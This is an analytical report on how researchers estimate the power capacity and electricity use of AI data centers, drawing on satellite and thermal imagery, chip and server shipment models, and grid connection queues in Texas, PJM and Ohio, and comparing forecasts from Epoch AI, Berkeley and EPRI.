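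The building's size exposed the error, and some researchers use size as their main evidence of power capacity. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates missing power capacities with a machine-learning model based on floor area and local climate. The method works for any building with a known outline, even if its cooling equipment is hidden. But AI servers use much more power per square foot than older ones, so a model trained on ordinary data centers is likely to underestimate the capacity of new AI buildings.

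Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside. Its researchers need permits, disclosures or chip counts instead. One of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators. This gap matters because Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest in the database, at 1,037 MW of IT power. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as servers use more power in the same space.

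Backup generators can also lead analysts to underestimate a site's power demand. Operators have often installed enough to run the whole site, so adding up the capacity of the generators in an air permit gives a reasonable estimate of peak power. But at the largest AI data centers, backup capacity is increasingly much smaller than the load. Cleanview found permits for 360 MW of gas turbines at Abilene, and SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* describes the turbines as backup power. Eight buildings at 147 MW each would need about 1,176 MW. An analyst who assumed that the turbines could power the whole campus would underestimate its demand by more than two-thirds.

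Plans also change after a company files them. In January 2025, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase in Wisconsin. That November, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027, when a fourth building would open, but warned that the estimate was more speculative than most. By May 2026, Microsoft was regrading the land for nine smaller buildings besides the first two. Epoch AI now projects 2,263 MW of IT power in May 2028, or about 2.7 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. In about eight months, the projected size fell by nearly a fifth and the completion date moved back by more than half a year.

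Even a perfect estimate of a site's power may not show who uses the site. AI companies rent capacity from cloud companies under agreements that are often secret, and several customers may share one campus. Epoch AI therefore labels many users as likely or speculative. In its Omaha record, for example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as a speculative user, although it is sure that Google owns the chips.

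### Telling whether a site is running

The method estimates the maximum power a site could draw, which can be well above its actual use. Epoch AI warns about this in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, and elsewhere puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity. A building that looks complete may also stand empty for months while technicians install the servers.

Ordinary satellite images sometimes show signs that a data center is operating. Moving fans can leave colored smears because a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, on a campus in Inner Mongolia, used these smears to help date when three buildings started operating, and for one of them it also used parked cars. About nine months after the first building started up, water vapor above its cooling towers suggested that it was still running.

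Thermal cameras, which record heat, give more direct evidence. SynMax, an energy data company, flies them over data centers on drones to look for warm cooling equipment. It charges $1,000 for a dedicated flight, so it has an interest in showing that other sources are wrong, but the errors it has reported in those sources go in both directions. An industry database listed a 50 MW hall at the Vineland Data Center as operating since October 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that the hall looked complete in March 2026 but was giving off no heat that would suggest it was running. The same database listed a 52 MW hall in Red Oak, Texas, as under construction and due to start at the end of February 2026. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* reports that the hall was already running on January 21.

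The thermal images could help settle a disagreement over when buildings at Abilene started up. The industry database had the first two buildings starting up on July 31, 2025, while Epoch AI dated the second to late December. In late 2025, SynMax found the cooling equipment warm at both and concluded that they were fully operational. The dates may partly reflect different definitions, since a building can run some of its servers long before all of them are installed.

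Images of warm cooling equipment show that something inside the building is using electricity. SynMax treats the warmth as definitive evidence of AI work, but idle AI servers and servers doing other work also give off heat.

A cold thermal reading can also be ambiguous. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* describes a flight over the Wisconsin campus in August 2026, four months after Microsoft began operating the first facility there. The cooling equipment beside one hall was warm in some sections and cooler in others, which suggested a partial load. A second hall gave no strong signal because its cooling units are on the sides of the building, mostly hidden from an overhead camera. Midday sun had also warmed the surrounding concrete and reduced the contrast.

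The same flight report lists the two halls at 114 MW together, less than a third of Epoch AI's 369 MW for the first building. The gap is far larger than a factor of 1.4. Thermal images cannot resolve it, because SynMax uses them to check whether equipment is warm and does not convert the heat into megawatts. MISO, the regional grid operator, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026, which fits the larger estimate better, although planned loads often arrive late.

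Satellites may eventually do some of this work where drones cannot fly. In December 2025, SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, that shows its cooling systems and substations, with details as small as 3.5 meters (SatVu, 2025). The company launched another thermal satellite with the same resolution in March 2026. The Federation's analyst recommends testing such images on AI data centers.

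A site with its own gas plant also emits pollution that satellites can detect. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used hourly measurements from a NASA satellite instrument to track the rising output of the plant that powers Colossus 2. Each pixel covers about nine square kilometers, so the technique suits large plants whose exhaust stands out from other pollution nearby.

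### How much of the world the database covers

When the database opened, its 13 sites, all in the United States, held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a share of 44% for 86 sites in September 2026, and by December 3 the estimate was 46%. Epoch AI calculates the share by dividing the total computing capacity of the sites in the database by an estimate for all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold. Both numbers are uncertain, so the 90% confidence interval runs from 30% to 79%.

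Epoch AI excludes some of the missing sites by design. It mostly covers data centers that opened in 2024 or later, and in the United States it looks for those that will have roughly 100 MW or more of IT power when complete. It includes a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely, so its record of future capacity is less complete beyond two or three years. Other sites are missing because they are hard to find. Smaller data centers attract less news, and some occupy parts of existing buildings in cities, with few visible signs of what is inside. Countries that publish few permits are also underrepresented. Globaia points out that only three of the 86 sites in September were in China.

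If the 15.1 GW of IT power in the database supports 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, all AI computing needs roughly 33 GW, with a range of 19 to 50 GW based on the coverage estimate's confidence interval. This assumes that the missing sites need as much power per unit of computing as the ones in the database. Many of them probably hold older, less efficient chips, in which case 33 GW is too low.

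## Estimating power from chip and server shipments

Analysts can estimate how much power data centers need from sales of chips and servers. These sales include equipment at sites nobody has found, whereas satellite images and permits help only after someone has found the site. Analysts can do this for one site if they know how many chips it holds, or for a country if they know how many were shipped there.

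### From chips to megawatts at one site

When Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips at a site, it uses this formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip is a server's rated power divided by its number of accelerators, so it includes a share of the power used by the server's ordinary processors, memory and fans. The factor of 1.14 covers the computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI bases it on expert advice and on Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. It uses the same factor for every type of chip.

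Nvidia's server with eight H100 GPUs, for example, has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.275 kW per GPU. A site with 100,000 of these GPUs would need:

100,000 × 1.275 kW × 1.14 ≈ 145 MW of IT power

More often Epoch AI knows the power and wants the number of chips, so it runs the calculation backward:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × 1.14)

Chip power is the rating of the accelerator alone, which is 700 watts for an H100. Server overhead is the whole server's power divided by its accelerators' power. For the H100 server, this is 10.2 ÷ 5.6, or 1.82. Including IT equipment outside the server raises the ratio to 2.08. The same ratio for the GB200 system is only 1.74, which Epoch AI also applies to chips from companies other than Nvidia. Using 1.74 for the site above would give an estimate of 119,000 GPUs instead of 100,000.

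The analyst also has to identify which chips a data center uses. If the owner has not said, Epoch AI infers this from its estimates of which chips the company was buying at the time, allowing one quarter between sale and use. For example, it assumes that a Google building opening in early 2026 holds a mix of two generations of TPU. To add up different chips, it converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing their combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of one H100, about 1,979 trillion operations a second.

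Because the formula uses rated power, it gives a site's capacity and would overstate its actual electricity use.

### From shipments to a national total

Smith and colleagues estimate electricity use for all US data centers without a list of sites. Their model begins with shipment data from the International Data Corporation (IDC). In IDC's figures, annual server shipments grow from 5.9 million in 2024 to 9.1 million in 2028, and the researchers extend the trend to 10.6 million in 2030. Accelerator shipments grow from just over 7 million to 19 million. In 2024, 73% of the accelerators were GPUs. The rest were custom chips (ASICs), which companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon design for their own data centers.

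The researchers then allocate the chips to servers, mostly using data from Omdia. GPU servers have two, four or eight GPUs, and servers with custom chips have an average of six, or five from 2026. A rack of 72 GPUs counts as 18 servers with four GPUs each. This gives more than 1.5 million new accelerated servers in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2030. The model also includes some AI servers that have no accelerators but have more memory and faster networking than ordinary machines.

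To find how many servers are running, the researchers calculate the installed base, which is everything bought in earlier years and still in use:

installed base = last year's installed base + new shipments − retirements

This projection is based on a five-year life for accelerated servers, so those shipped in 2025 drop out of the count in 2030. The installed base had 4.2 million accelerated servers in 2024. In 2030 it is projected to have nearly 19 million AI servers of all kinds and 29.6 million conventional servers.

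Multiplying the number of servers of each type by their average power and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the servers' electricity use. Much the same method works for storage and networking, using a typical wattage for each device. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025), the previous edition of the study, uses 6 to 7 watts for a hard disk, 11 for a flash drive and 700 for the type of switch that links AI servers. These wattages are rules of thumb, but they can cause only a small error because networking used only 4.5% of data-center electricity in 2024. Omdia's own estimates also divide power among servers, storage and networking in similar proportions.

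Finally, the researchers multiply the electricity used by this equipment by a PUE for each type of data center. They get the PUEs by simulating different cooling systems in local weather. The national average falls from 1.45 in 2024 to 1.36 in 2030, as more computing moves to efficient buildings with liquid cooling.

### The average power of a server

The national total depends heavily on how much power an AI server draws over a year. The model treats the server as either working or idle:

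average power = utilization × operating power + (1 − utilization) × idle power

Operating power is a fraction, *f*, of the server's rated power, *R*. The previous Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report sets *f* at 70% and tests values from 60% to 80%. Idle power is 20% of *R*. For a server that does inference, the industry's term for running a trained model to answer requests, the researchers assume a server utilization of 20% in 2030. Its average power is therefore:

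R × (0.2f + 0.8 × 0.2) = R × (0.2f + 0.16) = 0.30R

A training server, at 80% utilization, averages twice as much:

R × (0.8f + 0.2 × 0.2) = R × (0.8f + 0.04) = 0.60R

One of the study's alternative cases raises both the utilization of inference servers and the idle power to 30%:

R × (0.3f + 0.7 × 0.3) = R × (0.3f + 0.21) = 0.42R

For the 10.2 kW server, these averages come to 3.1, 6.1 and 4.3 kW. Smith and colleagues do not restate the value of *f* in the new edition, but their results are consistent with 70%. They assume that training accounts for about a fifth of AI server power in 2030. Weighting the two kinds of server accordingly gives 0.36R in the main forecast and 0.46R in the alternative case. The second is 28% higher, matching the increase in average power they report.

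An inference server's average power is most sensitive to the assumed idle power. The server uses more than half of its electricity while idle, so changing *f* to 60% or 80% moves the average only to 0.28R or 0.32R. Raising utilization alone to 30% gives 0.35R, and raising idle power alone to 30% gives 0.38R. At an idle power of 50%, which some industry experts consider possible, the average would be 0.54R, 80% more than in the main forecast.

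### The results and their range

In the main forecast, data-center electricity use grows from 192 TWh in 2024 to 649 TWh in 2030, with increases of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026. Smith and colleagues also calculate what happens if some of their assumptions are wrong:

| Case | Changed assumption | Use in 2030 | Difference | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | none | 649 TWh | – | 11.8% |
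| Fewer accelerators | 15% fewer GPUs and custom chips | 578 TWh | −10.8% | 10.5% |
| More custom chips | 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh | +2.4% | 12.1% |
| Shorter lifetime | accelerated servers last 4 years | 590 TWh | −9.1% | 10.7% |
| Higher inference energy | 30% inference utilization and 30% idle power | 782 TWh | +20.6% | 14.2% |
| All low values | every parameter at its lowest | 521 TWh | −19.6% | 9.5% |
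| All high values | every parameter at its highest | 843 TWh | +29.9% | 15.3% |

The last two rows also vary the utilization of training servers between 75% and 85%, and the highest case extends the lifetime of accelerated servers to 5.5 years. The researchers think the parameters are unlikely to all reach their extremes at once. But electricity use could still fall outside the range of 521 to 843 TWh, because they keep PUE and operating power fixed and do not model technological breakthroughs or shortages of grid power.

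AI servers use 55% of all data-center electricity in the main forecast for 2030, not counting the cooling and power losses they cause. In the case with 15% fewer accelerators, total electricity use is 10.8% lower, which implies that accelerated servers and their overhead make up roughly 72% of the total in the main forecast. At the PUE of 1.136 that the researchers expect for AI facilities in 2030, the share would be only about 62%, so many AI servers in the model are apparently in less efficient buildings.

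A shorter server lifetime reduces estimated electricity use because the researchers keep shipments the same, so earlier failures or retirements leave fewer servers running. They argue that companies already account for chip lifetimes when deciding how many to buy. If companies ordered replacements for chips that failed sooner than expected, this reduction would shrink or disappear. The evidence on lifetimes is contradictory. The researchers cite an unnamed Google architect who expected GPUs to last one to three years, but also a statement by Google that its eight-year-old TPUs were still fully used.

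### How reliable the shipment counts are

Market analysts estimate chip shipments by combining manufacturers' reports with data on chip and memory production. They often estimate revenue first and divide it by an assumed average price. If a company earns $30 billion from accelerators, an average price of $30,000 implies that it sold 1 million, while $25,000 implies 1.2 million. A mistake about the price, or about the mix of cheap and expensive models, therefore makes the count wrong.

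Forecasts are even less certain, especially beyond the six months to two years covered by customers' orders. Smith and colleagues compared several editions of the IDC and Omdia data and found that forecasts of accelerator shipments in 2030 had fallen by as much as half. Revenue forecasts rose over part of the same period because manufacturers were moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. IDC now converts future high-end GPUs into equivalents of a current model, Nvidia's B300, based on their silicon area. Power use grows with that area, so halving the number of chips does not necessarily halve electricity use. Even so, the 15% cut that the researchers test is small compared with past revisions.

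Revisions also change estimates for past years. The previous Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report estimated that data centers used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023. The new edition implies about 168 TWh, mainly because IDC lowered its GPU counts and the researchers lowered their estimate of how much power inference servers use.

Custom chips are the hardest to count because manufacturers report their revenue from them as a single sum, and the companies that use them rarely disclose how many they have. Omdia forecasts far more custom chips than IDC does, though Omdia's figures may include chips not used for AI.

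IDC also has no separate US figure for custom chips, so the Berkeley model assigns all worldwide shipments to the United States. Some of these chips are elsewhere, since Google rents out TPUs in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Hong Kong. In the case with 15% more custom chips, the 2030 forecast rises by 15 TWh, which implies that custom chips account for about 100 TWh of it. If a quarter of them were abroad, the US total would be about 25 TWh, or 4%, too high. A wrong assumption about idle power could cause a much larger error.

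### Why chips sold are not chips running

A new accelerator must be built into a server, delivered and installed in a building with enough power and cooling before it uses any electricity in a data center. The Berkeley model does not separately count servers that have shipped but are not yet running. If the delay is one quarter, as Epoch AI assumes, about 1.1 million of the accelerated servers shipped in 2030 would not yet be running at the end of the year, or roughly 6% of the AI servers in the model.

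The longer chips sit unused after delivery, the more shipments overstate current electricity use, even if every chip eventually goes into service. A company may receive its chips on time and then wait for a transformer or a grid connection. When buildings are the bottleneck, counting completed sites will give a better estimate for that year.

A chip can also be switched on while doing almost no work. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) followed 14 H100s on two servers in a commercial deployment for 18 days and found an average utilization of 0.11%. The operator may have kept some of that capacity for sudden increases in traffic. Two servers are too few to represent the industry, but the result shows why an analyst cannot assume that expensive chips are always busy.

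### Checking the assumptions against measured servers

Until recently, outsiders had few measurements to test these assumptions against. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that records the power of individual GPUs ten times a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (adapting a trained model to new data) and 405 runs of inference. Several other groups published measurements in 2025 and 2026. The measurements support the Berkeley figure for operating power fairly well, but leave more doubt about idle power and a great deal about utilization.

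The Berkeley value of 70% for operating power is based on *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), which combined measurements of an eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with public data from a cloud company's training runs. Even demanding jobs drew on average no more than 76% of the server's rated power. Estimates based on the full rating were wrong by 27–37%, while the paper's own model, which uses the number of calculations a server performs, was wrong by 11.4% on average. The type of job makes a large difference, as the nine workloads listed in the previous Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report averaged between 4.6 and 7.8 kW, or 45–76% of the rating.

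Some of the same researchers worked on the Berkeley model, but another laboratory has reached a similar result. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured servers with four H100s at the National Laboratory of the Rockies and used the data to simulate whole sites. Even with every server in use, simulated power peaked at about 73% of the rated total at a training and fine-tuning site and 80% at an inference site. Their ratings include only the GPUs and CPUs, so the percentages are not exactly comparable. The results suggest that 70% is a reasonable average, though perhaps slightly low for a busy inference server.

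Vadari found that an idle H100 draws 72 watts with no program loaded and 122 watts, or 17% of its rating, with one loaded. The newer B200 draws 182 watts with no program loaded and 234 watts, or 23% of its rating, with one. Nvidia's software keeps the chip's clock at full speed while a program is loaded so that the chip can respond quickly. The amount of memory in use makes almost no difference. Operators can remove nearly all the extra power used when a program is loaded by changing one software setting, and Vadari measured no delay in responses on the two types of chip tested with it.

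These figures are for GPUs alone, while the Berkeley assumption is for whole servers. The Brookhaven server drew about 18% of its rated power when idle. If it had no program loaded at the time, adding 50 watts for each of its eight GPUs would bring the share to 22%. That is close to the 20% in the main forecast and far from the 50% some experts mentioned.

Measurements from an academic cluster were less reassuring. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of 756 GPUs every second for 31 days. For jobs that answered live requests, GPUs with a program loaded were inactive 61% of the time and used 48% of their energy while inactive. These shares imply that an inactive GPU drew about 59% as much power as an active one. The Berkeley assumptions imply only 29%, since they put idle power at 20% of the rating and operating power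 at 70%. When the researchers replayed records of requests to commercial AI services on their own GPUs, the ratio was between 40% and 59%.

Part of the gap comes from the hardware. Most of the cluster's GPUs were cheaper models than those in the largest AI data centers, and the replays used one of these cheaper models, the L40S. According to Vadari, an idle L40S with a program loaded draws 29% of its rating, compared with 17% for an H100. Given the academic results, the 30% in the high-inference case therefore seems plausible for older and cheaper servers, which do a lot of inference, but less plausible for the newest ones.

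Over the month, the 756 GPUs used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at constant rated power. That falls between the Berkeley averages of 30% for inference servers and 60% for training servers, as expected for a cluster that did both.

The previous Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report assumed 40% utilization for inference servers. The new edition lowers this to 20% on the advice of industry experts. This change alone reduces an inference server's average power from 0.40R to 0.30R, but Smith and colleagues had almost no measurements to confirm the 20% figure.

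The limited evidence mostly points to low utilization. *gKSM* (2026), a study of an Alibaba Cloud service where customers run their own models, reports that a single copy of a model used only about 20% of a GPU's computing power at its peak. *Valve* (2026) also reports low average utilization, because operators keep spare capacity for bursts of requests. Lei and colleagues, however, found that GPUs with a program loaded were active between 24% and 86% of the time, depending on the type of traffic. None of these sources covers the whole fleet of a major AI company.

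The term "utilization" is also ambiguous. A server at 20% utilization might run at full speed for a fifth of the day or at a fifth of its maximum load all day. The Berkeley formula gives the same average power in both cases because it assumes that power rises linearly with load. Measurements show that power rises steeply at first and then levels off.

Vercellino and colleagues tested this with a language model on one server. At 25 requests a second, the server drew about 2.8 kW, or 80% of its rated power, and more requests hardly raised it. They judged that the server could handle up to 100 programming requests a second before responses became too slow. At 25 requests a second, a quarter of that maximum, the Berkeley formula would predict only about a third of rated power. Wang and colleagues also found that once a GPU reached its power limit, additional requests made users wait longer but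 did not increase its power draw.

Average power therefore depends on how operators distribute the work. Vercellino and colleagues simulated an inference site at 20% utilization and found that it used an average of 26% of its rated power, close to the Berkeley figure of 30%. But their simulation used only as many servers as the work needed and left the others idle. Spreading the same requests evenly over every server would have used considerably more power. Lei and colleagues tried both approaches on eight GPUs. Concentrating the work on fewer GPUs cut energy use to 56% of the original level while average utilization hardly changed, but the slowest 5% of requests took at least 80% longer.

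If companies spread requests across many chips to keep responses fast, the Berkeley forecast could be too low by more than its high-inference case allows. But they also have a strong reason to handle many requests together, which saves electricity and requires fewer chips. Wang and colleagues found that handling 256 requests at once instead of one cut the energy per word fragment generated by a factor of 17 to 72.

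The large AI companies have records that would show which practice prevails. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the power of the machines that run Google's Gemini assistant, including those kept idle in reserve. A typical text request used 0.24 watt-hours, compared with 0.10 by a narrower method that mainly counts active accelerators. Energy per request does not show how busy the servers were or how many Google needed. But dividing the average power in such records by the servers' rated power would give a single figure that the Berkeley researchers could use in place of their separate assumptions about operating power, idle power and utilization.

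## Forecasting from project lists and grid connection requests

Chip shipments indicate how much computing equipment companies can install, but not where they will install it, and customers' orders reach at most two years ahead. Grid planners need to know which substation will serve a new campus several years from now, so they work from lists of planned projects, which they compile from developers' announcements, permits and grid connection requests. These lists include sites long before anything is visible from a satellite, but developers will never build many of them.

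### From a list to a forecast

Forecasters first remove duplicates, since one campus can appear as an announcement, a permit and several connection requests. They then sort the projects by stage and give each stage a probability of completion. A construction schedule tells them how much of each campus should be open and filled with servers by the target year. Finally, they convert the power that developers have requested into the power that the sites will draw. Summed over all distinct projects, the calculation is:

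expected demand = Σ (requested power × probability of completion × share open by the target year × share of requested power used)

Suppose a utility has 10 GW of requests, of which 2 GW are duplicates. The utility and all the percentages below are invented.

| Step | Cautious forecaster | Optimistic forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Requests without duplicates | 8 GW | 8 GW |
| Under construction (3 GW) | 90% = 2.7 GW | 100% = 3.0 GW |
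| Contract signed (3 GW) | 40% = 1.2 GW | 80% = 2.4 GW |
| Early planning (2 GW) | 15% = 0.3 GW | 50% = 1.0 GW |
| Expected to be built | 4.2 GW | 6.4 GW |
| Open and filled by the target year | 80% = 3.4 GW | 90% = 5.8 GW |
| Expected peak demand | 60% = 2.0 GW | 70% = 4.0 GW |

Both forecasters use the same list, but one result is twice the other. Their completion rates explain only slightly more of the difference than the last two steps do. Those two steps are easy to confuse. Dominion's peak data-center demand is about 47% of the capacity in its service contracts, partly because many campuses are still filling up. A forecaster who used that 47% in the last row and also applied a separate share for ramp-up would count the same delay twice.

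The actual outcome can be far from the average the formula gives because a few very large projects make up much of the total. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, model data centers in Texas as arriving at random, about 26 a year, with an average demand of 225 MW each. Most Texas campuses are smaller than 500 MW, but the largest raise the standard deviation of the fitted sizes to 1,540 MW. With these values, Texas would add an average of 36 GW over six years. The standard deviation of that total would be about 20 GW even if the forecaster had the average growth rate exactly right.

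That rate of 6 GW a year is itself a guess, which Crosier and colleagues chose as a compromise between the utilities' figures and ERCOT's lower, adjusted ones. They also assume that projects arrive independently. Real projects compete for the same chips, turbines and investors, so many could fail at once, and the true range is probably wider.

### Why requests exceed what companies build

Applying for a grid connection can cost very little. Dominion's $250,000 study deposit comes to 83 cents per kilowatt for a 300 MW campus. At that price, a developer can afford to request connections at sites it will probably never use.

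Some applicants have no plans to run a data center. Land with a promised power supply is worth far more than land without one, so a speculator can request a connection, wait for approval and sell the site. James Burke, the chief executive of the power producer Vistra, told investors in November that request lists were overstated across the country and especially in Texas, "driven by speculation from developers" (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Vistra gains when people expect high demand, which makes the statement more credible, although the company also has reason to discourage rivals from building plants.

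Companies that intend to build often apply in several places and go ahead where they get power first. According to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, industry experts suspect the largest cloud companies of doing this but can't easily prove it, because applications for power have no standard disclosure rules. A Texas law directs the state's utility commission to make large customers disclose whether they have similar requests under review in Texas. It would not require a company to disclose a request for the same project in Ohio.

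Companies also pad individual requests. A developer that later needs more power than it requested may have to go through a new study and wait years, and there is almost no penalty for requesting too much. It is therefore rational to request enough power for the largest campus the company might ever want.

### Texas asks for evidence

Large-load requests to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, reached about 474 GW in June 2026, roughly 90% of it for data centers, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to a state senate committee. ERCOT's record peak demand, set on July 22, is 91.1 GW. The data-center requests total nearly three times the 148 GW of connections that the Berkeley researchers estimate for the whole United States in 2030, although some of the Texas requests are for later years.

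Taking such a list at face value produces strange forecasts. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that ERCOT's preliminary April forecast was for peak demand of about 368 GW in 2032, including more than 250 GW from large loads. Crosier and colleagues cite an ERCOT projection of 175 GW for the same year. If large loads accounted for the whole difference, the lower projection would include less than a quarter of the large-load demand in the higher one.

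ERCOT used to study requests one at a time, with a process designed for 40 to 50 projects. In 2026 it began a combined study called Batch Zero, which will tell each project how many megawatts it can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. To enter, a project needed an existing grid study and a computer model of how its equipment responds to disturbances. Vegas gives the preliminary results as of July 28:

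| Status | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW |
| Eligible, category undecided | 49 | 25 GW |
| Eligible as allocated load | 127 | 114 GW |
| Excluded, no computer model | 47 | 20 GW |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW |

ERCOT builds base load into the study's starting assumptions. Allocated load gets whatever power the grid can reliably supply each year. The excluded projects make up 59% of the requested power, but they are not all speculative. ERCOT allowed no extensions after July 10, so a serious developer that applied in the spring may have been too late.

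The cut was steeper at Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026), an article on an investment site, Oncor had 312 GW of large-load requests at the end of September, including 293 GW from data centers. It submitted 45 GW, or 14% of those requests, to Batch Zero. ERCOT provisionally accepted 24 GW as base load and 21 GW for allocation. Nexithon Technologies describes 10 GW of the base load as already energized. That figure probably refers to the approved size of the connections, since Data Center Frontier reported only 5.9 GW of large loads running in all of Texas in April.

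Projects in Batch Zero must post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt. For a 300 MW campus that is $15 million, or 60 times Dominion's study deposit. ERCOT also asks for documents such as purchase orders for equipment with long delivery times, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with the companies that will use the site. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* web page, both the developer and the utility must submit sworn statements. A developer that cannot prove its project is eligible loses its place.

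The checks were still under way in late 2026. ERCOT issued conditional classifications on September 3 and gave developers three business days to dispute them, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). Governor Greg Abbott had called for an audit of the list, and *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) describes the resulting survey. Nexithon Technologies reports that projects keep their classifications only if they pass the audit in December.

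Even the shortened list is too long to serve as a forecast. The 205 GW that ERCOT found eligible in July is more than twice its record peak and exceeds the Berkeley estimate for the whole country. A $15 million security payment deters speculators with little money, but it is small next to the billions a 300 MW AI campus costs, so a large company can still afford to hold several places on the list.

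The next few months will be a better test of the most advanced projects. In June, Billo reported that ERCOT expected about 3.9 GW of large loads to connect in the fourth quarter of 2026. That would add substantially to the 5.9 GW running in April, though newly connected sites may take years to reach full size.

### Screening in PJM and Ohio

PJM relies on its utilities to submit the large new loads they expect each year, then decides which ones to add to its own forecast. For its January 2026 forecast, PJM tightened this review by discounting projects that lacked signed service agreements or construction commitments. Partly for this reason, it forecast lower peak demand over the next few years than it had the year before, though it still forecast rapid long-term growth.

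A regional review can catch duplicate requests that no single utility would notice, but only if the utilities share their customers' names. The rules may change again soon. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission found that major grid operators' procedures for connecting large loads appeared inadequate, and told the operators to address issues including how they handle applications and studies.

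AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the data centers around Columbus, is a clear example of what happens when requests become expensive. It stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio in 2023 because its transmission lines could not serve them all, and pending requests grew to about 30 GW. In July 2025 state regulators approved a new tariff, designed mainly to protect other customers from the cost of unused power lines. A new data center larger than 25 MW must show that it can afford to pay for at least 85% of the power it signs up for, and must pay that amount for up to 12 years even if it uses less.

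AEP Ohio's list then shrank to about 13 GW, a drop of 57%. Most of the power on the old list had evidently been requested by developers who would not commit to paying for it. Some may have been serious but found better terms in another state, in which case their demand moved there. The remaining 13 GW is not a forecast either, because a developer can still withdraw before signing a contract, and one that signs for 500 MW and pays for 85% of it may draw less than that for years.

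### How much gets built

In October 2026, news outlets began reporting an estimate that developers will build about 35% of the data-center capacity they have announced in the United States. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) says the estimate is based on thousands of planned facilities. The article does not say who made the estimate, how they judged each project or by what date the capacity would be built. Without those details, the 35% figure is no better supported than the invented percentages in the table above.

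EconoTimes also mentions a Goldman Sachs estimate that about half of the capacity planned for the next few years might be ready on time. The two figures are compatible because a late project can still be finished and the near-term plans exclude the most distant proposals.

A completion rate is hard to interpret unless the forecaster says at what stage counting begins. In one large sample of US construction plans, about two-thirds of data-center projects historically went ahead. Projects usually enter such records once someone is planning a specific building. Nexithon Technologies counts from an earlier stage, the connection request, and reports that only 13% of the power plants and batteries that sought a US grid connection between 2000 and 2020 were built. Their developers also paid little to hold a place in line and had reasons to apply for several sites. Lists of large loads seeking grid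 connections are too new to have a comparable completion record.

In *Six things to know about BNEF's new US data center capacity outlook*, the energy research firm BloombergNEF raises its 2030 forecast by about 40 GW. The biggest reason is a 101 GW increase in announced projects. The firm apparently expects no more than about 40% of this newly announced capacity to open by 2030, which gives a rough indication of how an experienced forecaster treats new announcements.

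### EPRI's scenarios

The fullest public forecast based on project lists is *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization funded largely by utilities. It uses data for each state on data centers that were operating, under construction or announced. It forecasts that data centers will use 9–17% of US electricity in 2030, compared with 4–5% now.

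The range comes from different assumptions about which projects developers will finish. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, describes the two outer scenarios:

| Stage of project | Low scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Under construction | most open by 2030 | all |
| Advanced planning | 25% | all |
| Early planning | not mentioned | 30% |
| Share of US electricity in 2030 | 9% | 17% |

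In *Powering Intelligence*, a brief on the study, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues put the corresponding IT capacity at 56 GW in the Low scenario and 132 GW in the High scenario, up from 35–44 GW in 2024. A Medium scenario lies between them. The Low and High scenarios both include most of the projects under construction, so most of the 76 GW difference has to come from projects that haven't started construction. More accurate satellite images of construction sites would therefore narrow the range only slightly, and better information about contracts and financing would narrow it more.

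The forecast also depends on how heavily companies use the data centers they build. EPRI expects data centers' electricity use to grow from 177–192 TWh in 2024 to between 380 and 790 TWh in 2030. Those totals imply that their average power draw, including cooling, was roughly 55% of nominal IT capacity in 2024 and would be about 77% in the Low scenario and 68% in the High scenario in 2030. An increase is plausible, since AI campuses that train models run more steadily than older data centers. But if the share stayed at 55%, the High scenario would come to about 640 TWh instead of 790.

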